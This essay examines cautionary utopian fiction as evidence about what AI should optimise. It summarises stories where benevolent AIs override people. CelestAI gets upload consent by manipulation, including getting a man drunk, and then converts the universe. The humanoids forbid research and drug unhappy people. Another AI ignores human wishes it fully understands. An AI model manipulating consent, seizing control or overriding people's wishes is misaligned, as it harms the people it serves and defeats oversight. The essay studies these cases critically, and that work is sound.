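# Cautionary fiction as evidence about what AI should optimise

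## Near-miss utopia stories and the argument built on them

A near-miss utopia story is fiction in which a benevolent power gives people most of what they want but leaves out or overrides something the author expects readers to value. The power can be a government, a fleet of robots, an alien species or an artificial intelligence. The people are usually healthy and safe, but the author expects readers to recoil. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is the most famous example. Karnofsky's *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* groups it with *Gattaca* and *The Giver* as examples of a fairly common formula, utopia written as dystopia.

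Writers on AI safety cite these stories when they argue about alignment targets. An alignment target is what an AI's developers mean it to pursue or respect, such as human happiness, the satisfaction of people's preferences, or obedience to instructions. Choosing a target is a separate problem from making a machine adopt it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early paper on choosing a target, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) called the target "Friendliness" and described it as "the objective or thing-we're-trying-to-do". He proposed, roughly, that the target should be what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

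The stories question happiness more than any other target, partly because there is such an easy way to produce it. Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly, by drugs or changes to the brain, instead of through the things people normally enjoy. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work for electrical stimulation of certain brain regions, and to the science fiction writer Larry Niven, who gave human addicts the same wire in a 1969 novella. (In AI research the term also covers a system that tampers with its own reward signal.) The essay *Wirehead Hedonism* identifies two stock images that people use to argue against lifelong bliss: soma, the pleasure drug of *Brave New World*, and the rat that presses its lever until it dies of self-neglect. An AI told only to raise a happiness score might well resort to wireheading.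 Several writers of near-miss stories rule out wireheading and try to show that the result is bad anyway.

### Five stories

In *Brave New World*, a world government grows its citizens in bottles, conditions them from infancy to like the social role they will fill, and keeps them content with casual sex and the drug soma. They have comfort and peace, but no families, lasting love or serious art. The Savage, who grew up outside this system, claims "the right to be unhappy" in an argument with one of its rulers, and later kills himself.

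Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) follows Underhill, a small-town robot salesman who loses his trade to the humanoids, machines from another planet whose single directive is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. The humanoids take over all work and then forbid anything that might hurt anyone, including scientific research. They treat people who stay unhappy with drugs or brain surgery. At the end of the story, Underhill has nothing left to do and assures the machines that he is perfectly happy.

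Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) is about an AI whose maker gave it one wish, that people be happy, and 107 precautions, including never to lie and never to tamper with human minds. The AI becomes enormously powerful in about three hours and makes bodies young again. It then sends all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, each with newly made partners, because it has worked out that men and women cannot make each other as happy as possible. When ninety per cent of humanity has asked for the AI's death, one of the precautions shuts it down, but its arrangements stay in place.

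In "Three Worlds Collide", another 2009 story by Yudkowsky, human explorers meet two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children and base their whole morality on doing so. The Superhappies, who are much more powerful, have abolished their own pain and cannot bear anyone else's. They propose that all three species change. Humans would lose pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, and would start eating their own children before they became conscious. Humanity accepts in one ending. In the other, the crew cuts the route to Earth by blowing up the star of an inhabited system while most of its fifteen billion people are still there.

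"Friendship is Optimal" (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, uses the cartoon *My Little Pony* as its setting. A games studio builds an AI, CelestAI, to run an online game and gives it one goal, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI learns to move human minds into the game, a process that destroys their bodies, and persuades nearly everyone to agree to it. After the last human outside the game dies, CelestAI begins turning the Earth, and then the rest of the universe, into computers to run the game.

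Only three of the five stories have a machine in charge. In Huxley's, a state is in charge, and *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the opening chapter of Yudkowsky's "Three Worlds Collide", is set in a history where "AI never worked". People cite both alongside the others because all five show something strong enough to rearrange human life pursuing a goal that sounds kind, and where that goal leads.

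### What separates them from tales of hostile machines

In older robot stories, a creation turns on its maker. Isaac Asimov disliked this theme, which he called the "Frankenstein complex", and in his story "Runaround" (1942) he set out the Three Laws of Robotics. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads Williamson's novelette as a reply to Asimov. By 1947 the readers of *Astounding Science Fiction* knew the benevolent robot well, and Williamson reexamined it rather than returning to the monstrous kind. His humanoids never rebel, but they take the duty to prevent harm to an extreme at which much of ordinary life counts as harmful.

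If a machine attacks its owners, the obvious lesson concerns control, and the remedies are stronger restraints or a better off switch. The machine in a near-miss story does what its makers built it to do, so the reader blames the goal they gave it. In "Failed Utopia #4-2", Yudkowsky rules out ignorance as the explanation. When the hero, Stephen Grass, protests at losing his wife, the AI answers that it understands him fully, can predict every argument he will make, and knows how humans would have wished it programmed had they foreseen the consequences, but has no motive to act on that knowledge. In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed a target for AI very close to the wishes that this one knows and ignores.

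"Friendship is Optimal" includes both an obviously bad outcome and a more attractive one. According to TV Tropes' reader-written guide to the story, CelestAI's designer, Hanna, had earlier built an AI called Loki for another game, and her team shut it down when it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. A different programmer's AI comes close to releasing a plague that would fix every human face in something like a smile. CelestAI destroys this second AI, whose goal is more crudely wrong because it pursues an outward sign of happiness instead of happiness itself. Readers need no persuading that this goal is bad, but CelestAI's own world is attractive enough that, as the same guide notes, they sometimes miss the warning.

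The border is less clear than this suggests. CelestAI is not allowed to upload anyone without consent, but Hanna's definition of consent does not require the person to be informed or sober. One character agrees after CelestAI apparently gets him drunk for that purpose. A critic could fairly blame a badly drafted safeguard rather than the drive to satisfy values.

### The argument in numbered steps

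Put in general form, with T standing for any target, the argument people draw from these stories runs as follows.

1. A powerful machine pursues target T.
2. It succeeds.
3. The result is bad.
4. So T is the wrong target.

The move from 3 to 4 depends on the unstated premise that if T were the right target, a world in which a machine had fully achieved T would be a good one. Given this premise, the conclusion follows, because a bad world would show that T was not the right target. Anyone who wants to keep T must therefore reject the premise or one of the steps, and each of them can be disputed.

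**Step 1** requires the machine in the story to have the target under discussion. People who cite these works usually have human happiness or satisfied preferences in mind, but the fictional targets are odder. Williamson's humanoids have duties to serve, obey and guard, and the duty to guard overrides the duty to obey. Huxley's rulers want stability at least as much as contentment. CelestAI satisfies values *through friendship and ponies*, a condition no philosopher has defended. The Superhappies propose a compromise among the values of three species. "Failed Utopia #4-2" comes nearest to happiness as such, but even there the goal includes 107 precautions. If the odd part of the target causes the harm, optimising happiness or satisfied preferences alone may not.

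**Step 2** requires that the story's world is what success at T would look like. The plot of "Failed Utopia #4-2" depends on the AI's finding that the desires of men and women can't be reconciled without altering minds. Yudkowsky stipulates this. A reader who thinks it false of actual people has no reason to expect an actual happiness-maximiser to break up marriages, and there is a long-running dispute over how much an author may stipulate in this way. One commenter raised a similar doubt about the Superhappies in a later discussion of the chapter *Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, arguing that many humans would kill themselves on hearing the offer, and that beings who hate suffering should have seen the other species' resistance as a sign that they were negotiating badly. If that is right, the Superhappies are failing at their own goal.

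The lever-pressing rat is a flawed picture of success for the same reason. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a wiki essay on the story, includes a note that wanting and liking run on different circuits in the brain. Stimulation might therefore produce frantic pressing without pleasure, and a rat that felt no pleasure would be a poor argument against pleasure.

**Step 3** depends on the reader's verdict, which is not always the one the author intended. *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fans, describes readers of "Friendship is Optimal" as evenly split between those who see a utopia and those who see a particularly horrifying dystopia. According to the essay, the typical reaction is that the place would be hell and still better than the world we have. So "bad" needs a standard of comparison, which the four-step argument does not specify. CelestAI's world could be worse than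 the best achievable future and better than the present.

The result was even more awkward for Yudkowsky with "Three Worlds Collide". He labelled the ending in which humanity refuses the Superhappies' bargain the "True" one, and it closes with a crew member's toast to living and occasionally being unhappy. But according to All The Tropes, one of the most common responses is that the ending in which humanity accepts is better. The essay argues that this is because the usual case against wireheading does not fit the Superhappies. People object to wireheading because it would stop a person making friends and learning things, whereas the Superhappies have friends, invent things, and came to the meeting point out of the same curiosity as the humans. Refusal also kills billions of people, so readers who prefer the bargain may only want to avoid those deaths.

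People can also recoil from a future because it is strange. *Eutopia is Scary* describes an exercise in which Yudkowsky designed a future to shock himself without deliberately making it worse. For example, he removed textbooks and made talking about science in public as rude as giving away the end of a film. The resulting future, with all its discomforts, seemed to him better than any he had dared to propose seriously. Since a world he judged to be good could shock him, a reader's shock at CelestAI's Equestria might come from its strangeness or from something wrong with it.

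**Step 4** requires that T is what deserves the blame. Stephen Grass objects mostly to what the AI does to him against his will, and the AI admits that his objection is not on its list of prohibitions. A defender of happiness as the goal can answer that the maker should have added a 108th precaution, about consent. The critic will reply that the maker already thought 107 precautions were very careful, and that a machine that optimises only for happiness will find whatever the list leaves out. Much of the disagreement over these stories is about whether the flaw is a gap in the safeguards, which more work could close, or a goal that no safeguards can make safe, and a story with one machine and one list cannot settle that question.

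"Wrong" is also ambiguous. TV Tropes mentions hints that Hanna foresaw most of what CelestAI would do and went ahead because a less friendly AI would otherwise have been built first. On that reading, satisfying values through friendship and ponies was a poor ideal but possibly the right choice. Even a reader who accepts all four steps for the fictional machine would still need to show that they hold for real ones. The danger there is generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating made-up events as if they were observed cases.

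MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues for the same underlying worry without fiction. He claims that an excellent future is fragile, partly because value may behave like a product of several factors. If a world scores 0.9 on each of four factors and zero on the fifth, its average score is 0.72 but the product is zero. Near-miss stories apply something like the product rule to worlds where one factor is close to zero and the rest are high. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the same series, warns against concluding that great futures must therefore be very unlikely. Aircraft are common, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, because people aimed at flight.

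### Intuition pumps

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for an imagined case designed to draw out a particular judgement. Its inventor arranges the scene so that the audience reaches the conclusion unaided, rather than proving it. Near-miss stories fit this description closely, and their writers have been fairly open about it. Yudkowsky says he wrote *Three Worlds Collide* to illustrate points about rational conduct and metaethics, the study of what moral claims amount to. Iceman wanted, among other things, to draw attention to AI safety.

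People often use Dennett's phrase as an insult, and he did aim it at arguments he thought misleading. His standard target was John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rulebook. Readers conclude that nothing in the room understands the language. Dennett objected that they conclude this because the scene makes it hard to imagine how much memory and knowledge of the world such a system would need.

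Dennett built and relied on intuition pumps himself. In one, a machine feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain, and the receiver reports a yellow sky and red grass. A technician then turns the plug over, and the receiver reports a blue sky. Nothing in the set-up determines which way round the plug should go, and Dennett took the case to show that even perfect technology could not compare two people's private experiences. He thought this pump was a good one, so calling "Failed Utopia #4-2" an intuition pump doesn't settle whether the intuition it draws out deserves trust.

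## The three kinds of claim a story is asked to support

Someone who brings up "Friendship is Optimal" in an argument about AI could be making a forecast that a machine like CelestAI will one day upload everybody, a claim that such a machine could, or a value judgement that it would be bad if one did. The forecast needs reasons to expect this outcome rather than others. The claim about possibility needs a mechanism that would work. The value judgement needs a description clear enough for people to judge and some reason to trust their judgement, but it doesn't need the outcome to be likely.

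The three claims are easy to confuse because one remark, such as "we know where that leads from *Brave New World*", can express all of them. The word "could" is also ambiguous. A philosopher may say a world could exist if its description contains no contradiction, while an engineer usually means, more strictly, that people could reach it from the present. Novelists write about faster-than-light travel without knowing how to build the ship, so a consistent story may show that a world is possible in the philosopher's sense without showing that people could reach it.

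### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

A little over a year before he published "Failed Utopia #4-2", Yudkowsky (2007) complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they first mentioned the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate has taken place, traces the name of the fallacy to a talk he gave in 2003.

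Storytelling and forecasting have different requirements. In *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of possible catastrophes for humanity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no successor. That may be much more probable than heroes beating off an army of robots, he wrote, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". He argued that if people get their sense of what is realistic from films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He called this "good-story bias" and suggested correcting for it by giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones. His argument was conditional, and he described the evidence on how people misjudge risks in general as ambiguous.

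Yudkowsky also cites "Biases of Science Fiction", a 2006 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. The post repeats a list of constraints that the physicist and novelist John Cramer drew up in 1990. A plot needs conflict, so the technology can't be powerful enough to remove it. Readers need a future they can recognise. The writer has to follow a handful of people, although real revolutions involve thousands. Characters also can't be much cleverer than the person writing them, which limits any story about a machine that is supposed to be cleverer than everyone.

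Hanson, in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, describes a loose intellectual community around "hard" science fiction whose members try to make projections that fit the best current understanding of the world. Yudkowsky answers that even the most diligent of these writers are storytellers first, and that correcting for known distortions would not be enough, because a plot can't express a probability distribution. To show this he wrote a parody in which the hero boarding an alien ship is carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent, with the rest spread over outcomes too minor to list. A novelist who thinks the stock market is 60 per cent likely to rise can write a character who is unsure about it, but still has to make the market rise or fall in the story.

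Each detail a writer decides on also lowers the probability of the whole story. Suppose a story depends on ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely. The chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent. People then give the combination a short name, such as "the Matrix scenario", which makes it seem like a single thing that either happens or doesn't.

Yudkowsky restates this in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He supposes, for illustration, that the idea that AIs will put people in capsules needs 100 bits to reach even odds, so its odds start at about one to 10<sup>30</sup>. After 98 bits the odds are one to four, and seven more bits bring them to 32 to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the idea worth considering, and somebody who opens with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that stage.

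The opening question also distorts the debate by setting its terms. *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies and a long war, so people ask who will win rather than how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much the future depends on how its makers set it up. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, though they rarely told him it would be like *2001*. He compared their question to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich.

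His last main objection gives the fallacy its name. Filmgoers treat films as historical precedents, even though they don't literally believe what they see. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the Terminator films, but people still ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if asking about a war on another planet or in a fourteenth-century Italian city. Similarly, people who have watched the Borg, the half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, expect anyone with a computer in their brain to be cold and pitiless, without asking why the computer should have that effect.

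Yudkowsky admits to having done this himself. In a discussion of superhuman intelligence, someone argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to expect much from connecting brains to computers, citing Tunç Blumenthal, a character in *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology of the book's travellers but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised he was talking about Tunç as if he had existed. Vinge chose to write him that way, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with Vinge's own best forecast. The choice may still be a clue to what a well-informed person thought, but it isn't an observation of a brain implant.

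### Which objections reach judgements of value

Yudkowsky's objections were all aimed at people who use films to predict things. By 2009 he was defending fiction as a way of arguing about morals. The two views are consistent, because some of his objections lose their force when the claim is only that an outcome would be bad.

A story doesn't supply a probability distribution, but readers can decide whether they would want to live in CelestAI's Equestria without knowing how likely CelestAI is. *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020), a short LessWrong essay, separates the question of whether a possible future is worth avoiding from the question of how probable it is. The essay treats a reader's real reaction to invented events as something the reader can learn from, and what they learn is about themselves. Probability matters once the reader moves from "this would be bad" to "so don't build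 it", because a decision about what to build depends on how often each design would go wrong.

Extra details make a forecast less likely to come true. When a story is used to judge a world instead, they don't make a bad world any less bad, but they do make it harder to tell what the reader is reacting to. A reader who hates the world of "Failed Utopia #4-2" may hate the separations, the newly made partners or the ignored protests, and only some of these have much to do with happiness as a goal.

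Framing is at least as serious a problem for values as for forecasts. A reader comparing the two endings of "Three Worlds Collide" can't choose a treaty under which the Superhappies cure only the humans who ask. If readers must choose between blissful captivity and painful freedom, a preference for freedom is weak evidence about how they would judge worlds with a good deal of both bliss and freedom.

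Treating an invented event as a precedent can distort judgements about a world as well as forecasts. Judging a world doesn't require it to have existed, but causal claims can slip in with the judgement. A commenter on *Learning from counterfactuals* imagines a novelist who wrongly believes that doing X will bring about Y, and writes a book in which the hero does X, Y follows, and everyone is happy. A reader who concludes that Y is good may be right, but one who concludes that X is good has fallen for propaganda, since an author who can guess what readers like can make any policy appear to lead to it.

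A cautionary tale works the same way in reverse. Williamson's humanoids follow their directive, and people end up idle and drugged. The reader can fairly conclude that this outcome would be bad. Whether a machine with the humanoids' directive would cause it is a separate, factual question that the reader can't answer from Williamson's plot.

The same commenter points out a smaller version of the problem within Y. The novelist also decides how the characters feel, and real people might feel differently. Williamson has his idle humans sink into despair. People are poor at predicting what will make them happy, so a reader who shares the despair may be misjudging what a life without work would be like. Even a pure value judgement about a story usually relies on a prediction about how people would feel.

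### How one imagined case can refute a principle

Improbable stories are perfectly good evidence against one kind of claim, the kind that contains the word "always". For example, the principle that more happiness is always better covers every pair of worlds, including ones that nobody expects to see, so a single pair in which the happier world is not the better one is enough to refute it.

The philosopher Michael Huemer explains in "The Use of Hypothetical Examples" how an imaginary case can refute a moral theory, replying to followers of Ayn Rand who refused to discuss such cases because they weren't real. If the theory were true, a certain act would be right in some situation. But the act would clearly be wrong in that situation, so the theory is false. The conclusion is about the theory as it stands, although both premises are about what would be the case. Saying "if this happened" doesn't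 imply that it is likely, just as a parent can say "if you lose your mittens, you'll get no pie" without expecting the child to lose them. Heck (2010), answering a question on the site AskPhilosophers, explains why moral claims can be tested this way. Someone who says that it is wrong to torture babies for fun means that any such torture would be wrong, not merely that all the torture so far has been.

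Applied to a near-miss story, the argument looks like this:

1. If more happiness is always better, then the world in the story, which contains more happiness than some other world, is better than that other world.
2. It is not better than that other world.
3. So more happiness is not always better.

This argument is valid, but it needs the standard of comparison that the four-step argument lacked. Readers who find CelestAI's Equestria horrible but still better than the present haven't supplied a counterexample, because the critic has to name a less happy world that is at least as good.

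Huemer also explains why anyone would use an imaginary case when real ones are available. Real cases mix together the factors that matter, whereas in an imaginary case we can change one and hold the rest fixed. He borrows an example from David Hume, in which everybody's stock of paper money doubles overnight and nothing else changes. The country would be no richer, because it would have the same labour and capital. No central bank could run that experiment, but thinking it through lets us distinguish money from wealth. By this standard most near-miss stories are poor thought experiments, because they change too many things at once. Huxley, for example, changed reproduction, education, sex, art, religion and the class system.

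The second premise is a judgement of value, and an author has less control over those than over facts. *Sind Gedankenexperimente in der praktischen Philosophie besonders?*, a German paper on whether thought experiments in ethics are special, observes that they often depend on evaluating a scenario correctly, while thought experiments elsewhere usually depend on describing it correctly. The paper adds that a thought experiment can't simply assume different moral principles from case to case. Yudkowsky can stipulate that the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" is unable to reconcile men and women, but not that what it does next is wrong. A committed defender of happiness may say that the resulting world is better than ours and that the reader's discomfort is a prejudice. The argument then needs a reason to trust the discomfort.

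The first premise requires that the case really contains the target. "With Folded Hands" counts against happiness as a target only if Underhill means it when he tells the humanoids that he is perfectly happy. If he says so only because he has seen what they do to unhappy people, the story contains less happiness than it appears to, and someone who thinks happiness is all that matters can condemn the humanoids as strongly as anyone else.

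Stories often leave questions like this open, and philosophers have found that this causes trouble even for very short ones. The standard example is Edmund Gettier's attack on the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In a case of the kind he made famous, a woman reads the correct time off a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but most people say she doesn't know the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* describes a difficulty that Timothy Williamson raised about such cases in 2007. The text leaves open whether the woman has other evidence. The story is not a counterexample if she has also just heard the time on the radio, because then she does know it, or if a friend has warned her that the clock is broken, because then her belief isn't justified.

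Williamson's solution was to claim only that if someone were in the position described, they would have a justified true belief without knowledge. Critics replied that this makes the argument depend on chance, since somewhere a real person may fit the description and also have heard the radio. Ichikawa and Jarvis, in *Thought-experiment intuitions and truth in fiction* (2009), relied instead on how people read. Much is true in a story without being stated, and readers assume that there was no radio. Anna-Sara Malmgren's solution, from 2011, is simpler. The argument requires only that someone could fit the description and have a justified true belief without knowledge, even if other people who fit it do not.

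Malmgren's version is probably the most useful one here. A critic of happiness only has to show that one way of filling in the details of "Friendship is Optimal" is a counterexample, not that all of them are. But the critic has to choose one and stick to it. If the uploaded ponies feel nothing, the story describes the extinction of humanity, and defenders of happiness will be as appalled as everyone else. The story counts against happiness only if the ponies are conscious and enjoying themselves as much as CelestAI claims. A reader who recoiled because they suspected that the ponies felt nothing has to assume that they are conscious and happy, and see whether they still recoil.

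### What the counterexample leaves open

Even if the counterexample works, it might show only that something besides happiness counts, and not how much. *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a prima facie duty, which is a consideration that counts in favour of an act but that others may outweigh, and a duty proper, which is what a person ought to do once everything has been weighed. The paper asks which of these an imaginary case is supposed to establish. Stephen Grass's protests make it plausible that consent matters, but they don't show whether it would matter more than, say, ending all disease if a machine had to choose.

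The paper is also sceptical about applying the result to real life. The usual procedure is to extract a principle from the imaginary case and apply it to a real case that is similar in the relevant respects. The paper argues that this is hopeless, because the real case will differ in other ways that may change the verdict. That is a minority position, and taken strictly it would rule out much of moral philosophy. But the worry has some force when the imaginary case involves an all-powerful alien species and the real one involves a company deciding how to train a chatbot.

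The refutation also leaves out probability. One counterexample in a billion cases is enough to disprove "always", but a designer wants to know how often a target would lead to disaster. Suppose one target produces the world of the story once in a thousand attempts and something wonderful the rest of the time, while another fails once in ten but has no famous story against it. The first target is still the better choice, even though the story refutes it as a universal principle.

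The best reply is that a powerful optimiser doesn't pick worlds at random. If happiness and goodness diverge only in a few strange worlds, but one of those worlds contains the most happiness, a machine maximising happiness will work to bring that world about, however improbable it would otherwise be. This is a serious argument, but it concerns how optimisers behave, so it needs support from mathematics or from experiments on machines. The story provides an example of such a world, but doesn't show that it would contain more happiness than any other, or that a real system would search hard enough to reach it.

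Refuting "more happiness is always better" also doesn't refute similar claims. Nearly every near-miss story is compatible with "more happiness is better, other things being equal", since other things in these stories are never equal. Nearly every one is also compatible with "more happiness is better, provided that nobody is forced". To refute that version, a critic needs a new case in which nobody is forced, and then another if the claim is qualified again.

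Showing that one target is wrong doesn't show which other target is right. People who reject happiness after reading "Failed Utopia #4-2" often move to satisfying people's preferences, or to doing as they are told. But "Friendship is Optimal" is about a machine that satisfies values, and Williamson wrote about machines whose directive begins with serving and obeying. If each story refutes the simple target closest to its machine's goal, a reader of all five still can't rank the targets. Choosing between them requires comparing how each would do across the same range of circumstances, and no author has much reason to write a story that does this.

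### Insight instead of evidence

If a story is poor evidence for a forecast and settles so little about targets, it may still be useful for putting an idea into someone's head. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and frequent contributor to LessWrong, argued for this in 2010, partly in answer to Yudkowsky and partly in answer to a puzzle posed by another contributor, Alex Flint, in *When does an insight count as evidence?*

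Flint started from the Bayesian view that a given body of information supports exactly one probability for any statement. He then compared two people. One is asked about P=NP, the computer science question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The axioms of set theory may already determine the answer, so in a sense this person has all the relevant information. But they can't find the proof, so they poll mathematicians and offer an estimate, which seems reasonable.

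The other person hears about an illness that affects one person in a million and a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and guesses that somebody who tests positive is probably ill. Even if the test never misses a real case, testing a million people will produce one true positive and about ten thousand false ones, so the chance is roughly one in ten thousand. The person protests that they were being rational given what they knew, since nobody had told them about this line of reasoning. Most people would say that they got it wrong. Yet both people had all the facts and lacked an insight. Flint asked when, if ever, an insight should count as evidence. One reply was that an insight improves the method a person uses to turn evidence into probabilities, and isn't quite evidence itself.

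Wei Dai treated insight as a separate category. One of the main things people can gain from a book is a hypothesis that they had never considered and that deserves a probability well above zero. A perfect reasoner would have no use for this kind of insight, because it would already have thought of every hypothesis and worked out all the consequences. Fiction can give people such a hypothesis even when it supplies hardly any evidence. Wei Dai's example was Vinge's 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the source of several ideas that shaped Wei Dai's life.

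This is more consistent with Yudkowsky's remarks about bits than it first appears. He thought that most of the work lay in finding the few hypotheses worth considering, and he objected to films because they present one hypothesis without the evidence needed to single it out. Wei Dai's point is that some of these hypotheses are worth considering wherever they came from. The test is whether the idea still makes sense without the story. "A machine may keep to the letter of a rule about consent while arranging for people to agree" makes sense without ponies, and a person can look for examples of it in software, law and advertising. The robot war in the Terminator films offers little to consider apart from the robots.

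*LLMs through the eyes of Vinge* (2026) finds that *A Fire Upon the Deep* and its companion novels bear an uncanny resemblance to working with today's language models. This is weak evidence that Vinge could predict the future, because a reader who already knows how things turned out can pick out the passages that match. That doesn't make the novels less useful as a source of ideas about how people might live with such machines.

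One commenter on Wei Dai's post objected to this division of labour, calling it a sad day when fiction is the best source of insight on a question. Another asked where else insight about things that don't yet exist could come from. The reply was that in a sane world people would analyse the future deliberately and ask what could happen, whereas a novelist asks which barely plausible setting would make an entertaining book. The commenter who replied illustrated the difference with *The Terminator* and the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its only goal. The commenter who had asked the question conceded the point, but added that if people had waited for serious studies, most of them would never have met these ideas.

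There is a strong case for preferring analysis to fiction for forecasts and claims of possibility, because analysis can state its assumptions and attach probabilities to them without having to serve a plot. Its advantage is smaller for judgements of value. The paperclip maximiser is itself a very short piece of fiction, and it works because almost everyone already agrees that a universe of paperclips would be a waste. CelestAI's world is harder to judge, and an analyst who had listed every feature of it would still have to ask someone whether it was good.

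## Why a reader's reaction might be evidence about values

Readers are the obvious people to ask whether an invented world is a good one, but by then they have spent an hour or more reading an author who wanted a particular answer. In February 2009, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who both wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, argued about how much this matters. They were discussing "Three Worlds Collide", a short novella that Yudkowsky had just published there in eight parts. He reports in *Three Worlds Collide* that the story was both widely popular and widely criticised.

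### The offer and the two endings

In *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part, the Superhappies offer terms that compensate each species for every change. The Babyeaters would have to stop eating children old enough to be conscious, and in return humans and Superhappies would take up child-eating. To compensate the other two species for giving up pain, the Superhappies would learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures, make art that humans like and have a sense of humour. They also offer humans a gift that the translation software can't name but that they believe would deepen love. They expect to have to force the Babyeaters to accept, and hope that humans will be more reasonable.

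Yudkowsky makes this offer hard to refuse, and Akon, the human commander, accepts it. He reflects that his own crew had not thought of compensating the Babyeaters, and that the Superhappies would probably have proposed the same terms even if they had been the weaker side. He expects the changed humans to be only slightly less than human, since they would still have art, stories and love. The crew could cut the aliens off by blowing up the star where the ships met, but then nobody could reach the Babyeaters, whose children would go on dying slowly in their parents' stomachs.

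Yudkowsky wrote two endings and let his readers affect which one would count as real. The fifth part breaks off as the Confessor, whose job is to stun anyone on board who goes mad, swings his stunner at somebody. In the first ending he stuns the ship's pilot, who is attacking Akon, and the bargain goes ahead. The second would become the "True Ending" only if a reader suggested it in the comments before the first appeared the next day. One reader proposed destroying Earth's sun. Several guessed the second ending, which was to destroy the star of Huygens, the colony that connects the aliens to the rest of humanity. Because the label "True" was partly a reward for guessing, it isn't simply Yudkowsky's judgment about who was right.

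In the ending where humanity accepts, crowds on Earth wait for the alien ships. A quarter of Akon's crew have killed themselves, and so have many people on Earth, often with their children. Akon pinches his arm to feel pain one last time and cries. In the last line, he lives happily ever after.

In the ending where humanity refuses, the Confessor stuns Akon instead. The ship returns to Huygens and gives the colony less than four hours' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of its children. The explosion cuts the Superhappies off from humanity but not from the Babyeaters, so they can still rescue the Babyeater children. Since that rescue, which had persuaded Akon, happens in either ending, the reader is left to weigh the loss of pain against the deaths of most of fifteen billion people.

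### Hanson's objection

One anonymous reader enjoyed the story but was worried by its effect. In a comment that Yudkowsky later quoted in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, the reader reported agreeing with him more than before, and took that as "a sign of manipulation and not of rationality". The reader added that philosophy presented as fiction seemed to affect people strongly even when the fiction was poor, and cited Ayn Rand. The comment appears under the fifth part and was apparently written before either ending was published, so the set-up alone had increased the reader's agreement.

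Hanson (2009) argued that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, though they don't like to admit it, so the dilemmas they consider, and the order in which they consider them, can change what they believe. A good writer makes this effect stronger. Hanson expected that Yudkowsky had chosen his dilemmas to move readers towards his own moral beliefs, and asked why those should be better than the beliefs of all the other authors who do the same. He preferred to read philosophers' explicit arguments.

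This objection applies even if the author doesn't lie. Suppose a reader believes that nobody should suffer if it can be helped and that nobody should change other people against their will. A story about a child in agony whom only an unwanted operation can save will weaken the second belief, while a story about a contented eccentric whom the authorities drag off for treatment will weaken the first. Two equally gifted authors could therefore move the same reader in opposite directions, depending on which book the reader picked up.

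Yudkowsky answered that he had taken care to set out the explicit arguments before he published the story. He had also made the Superhappies' case as strong as he could, because drama needs a strong opponent, which is why Frodo faces Sauron rather than a cockroach. Hanson replied that an author's explicit arguments elsewhere are no reason to be less wary of fiction, which makes sneaky persuasion easier. In a later comment, he said the question was whether ordinary readers could reasonably trust this author's judgement, given how much propaganda there is in stories that look similar.

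Hanson was right that a reader can't tell an honest storyteller from a propagandist by how moving the story is. He may have been too generous to philosophers, who also choose their cases and their order. In a 2012 study of moral dilemmas, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of the cases swayed professional philosophers about as much as it swayed everyone else. But academic writing does give critics numbered premises to attack, which is useful even if nobody is immune to framing.

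The comments on Yudkowsky's reply suggest that he controlled his readers less than Hanson's argument implies. One of the many readers who preferred the ending in which humanity accepts said that the story had "nudged me further in that direction". This reader couldn't see why pain was so important, since there is no physical pain on the internet and the internet seems to work. Such reactions are some evidence against the idea that readers simply absorb the author's view, but they don't refute Hanson, because nobody counted how many readers moved each way.

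Another reader's complaint supports Hanson. This reader agreed that the story presented the Superhappies' argument as well as possible, but thought it did not do the same for their ending. The refusal ending ran to two parts, with more insight into the characters and clever details such as the crew's use of emergency flags to manipulate the colony's prediction markets. The acceptance ending got one part, which the reader found dull and mostly about how horrible everyone thought the future would be. It felt to the reader like a blatant announcement that nobody should want this future.

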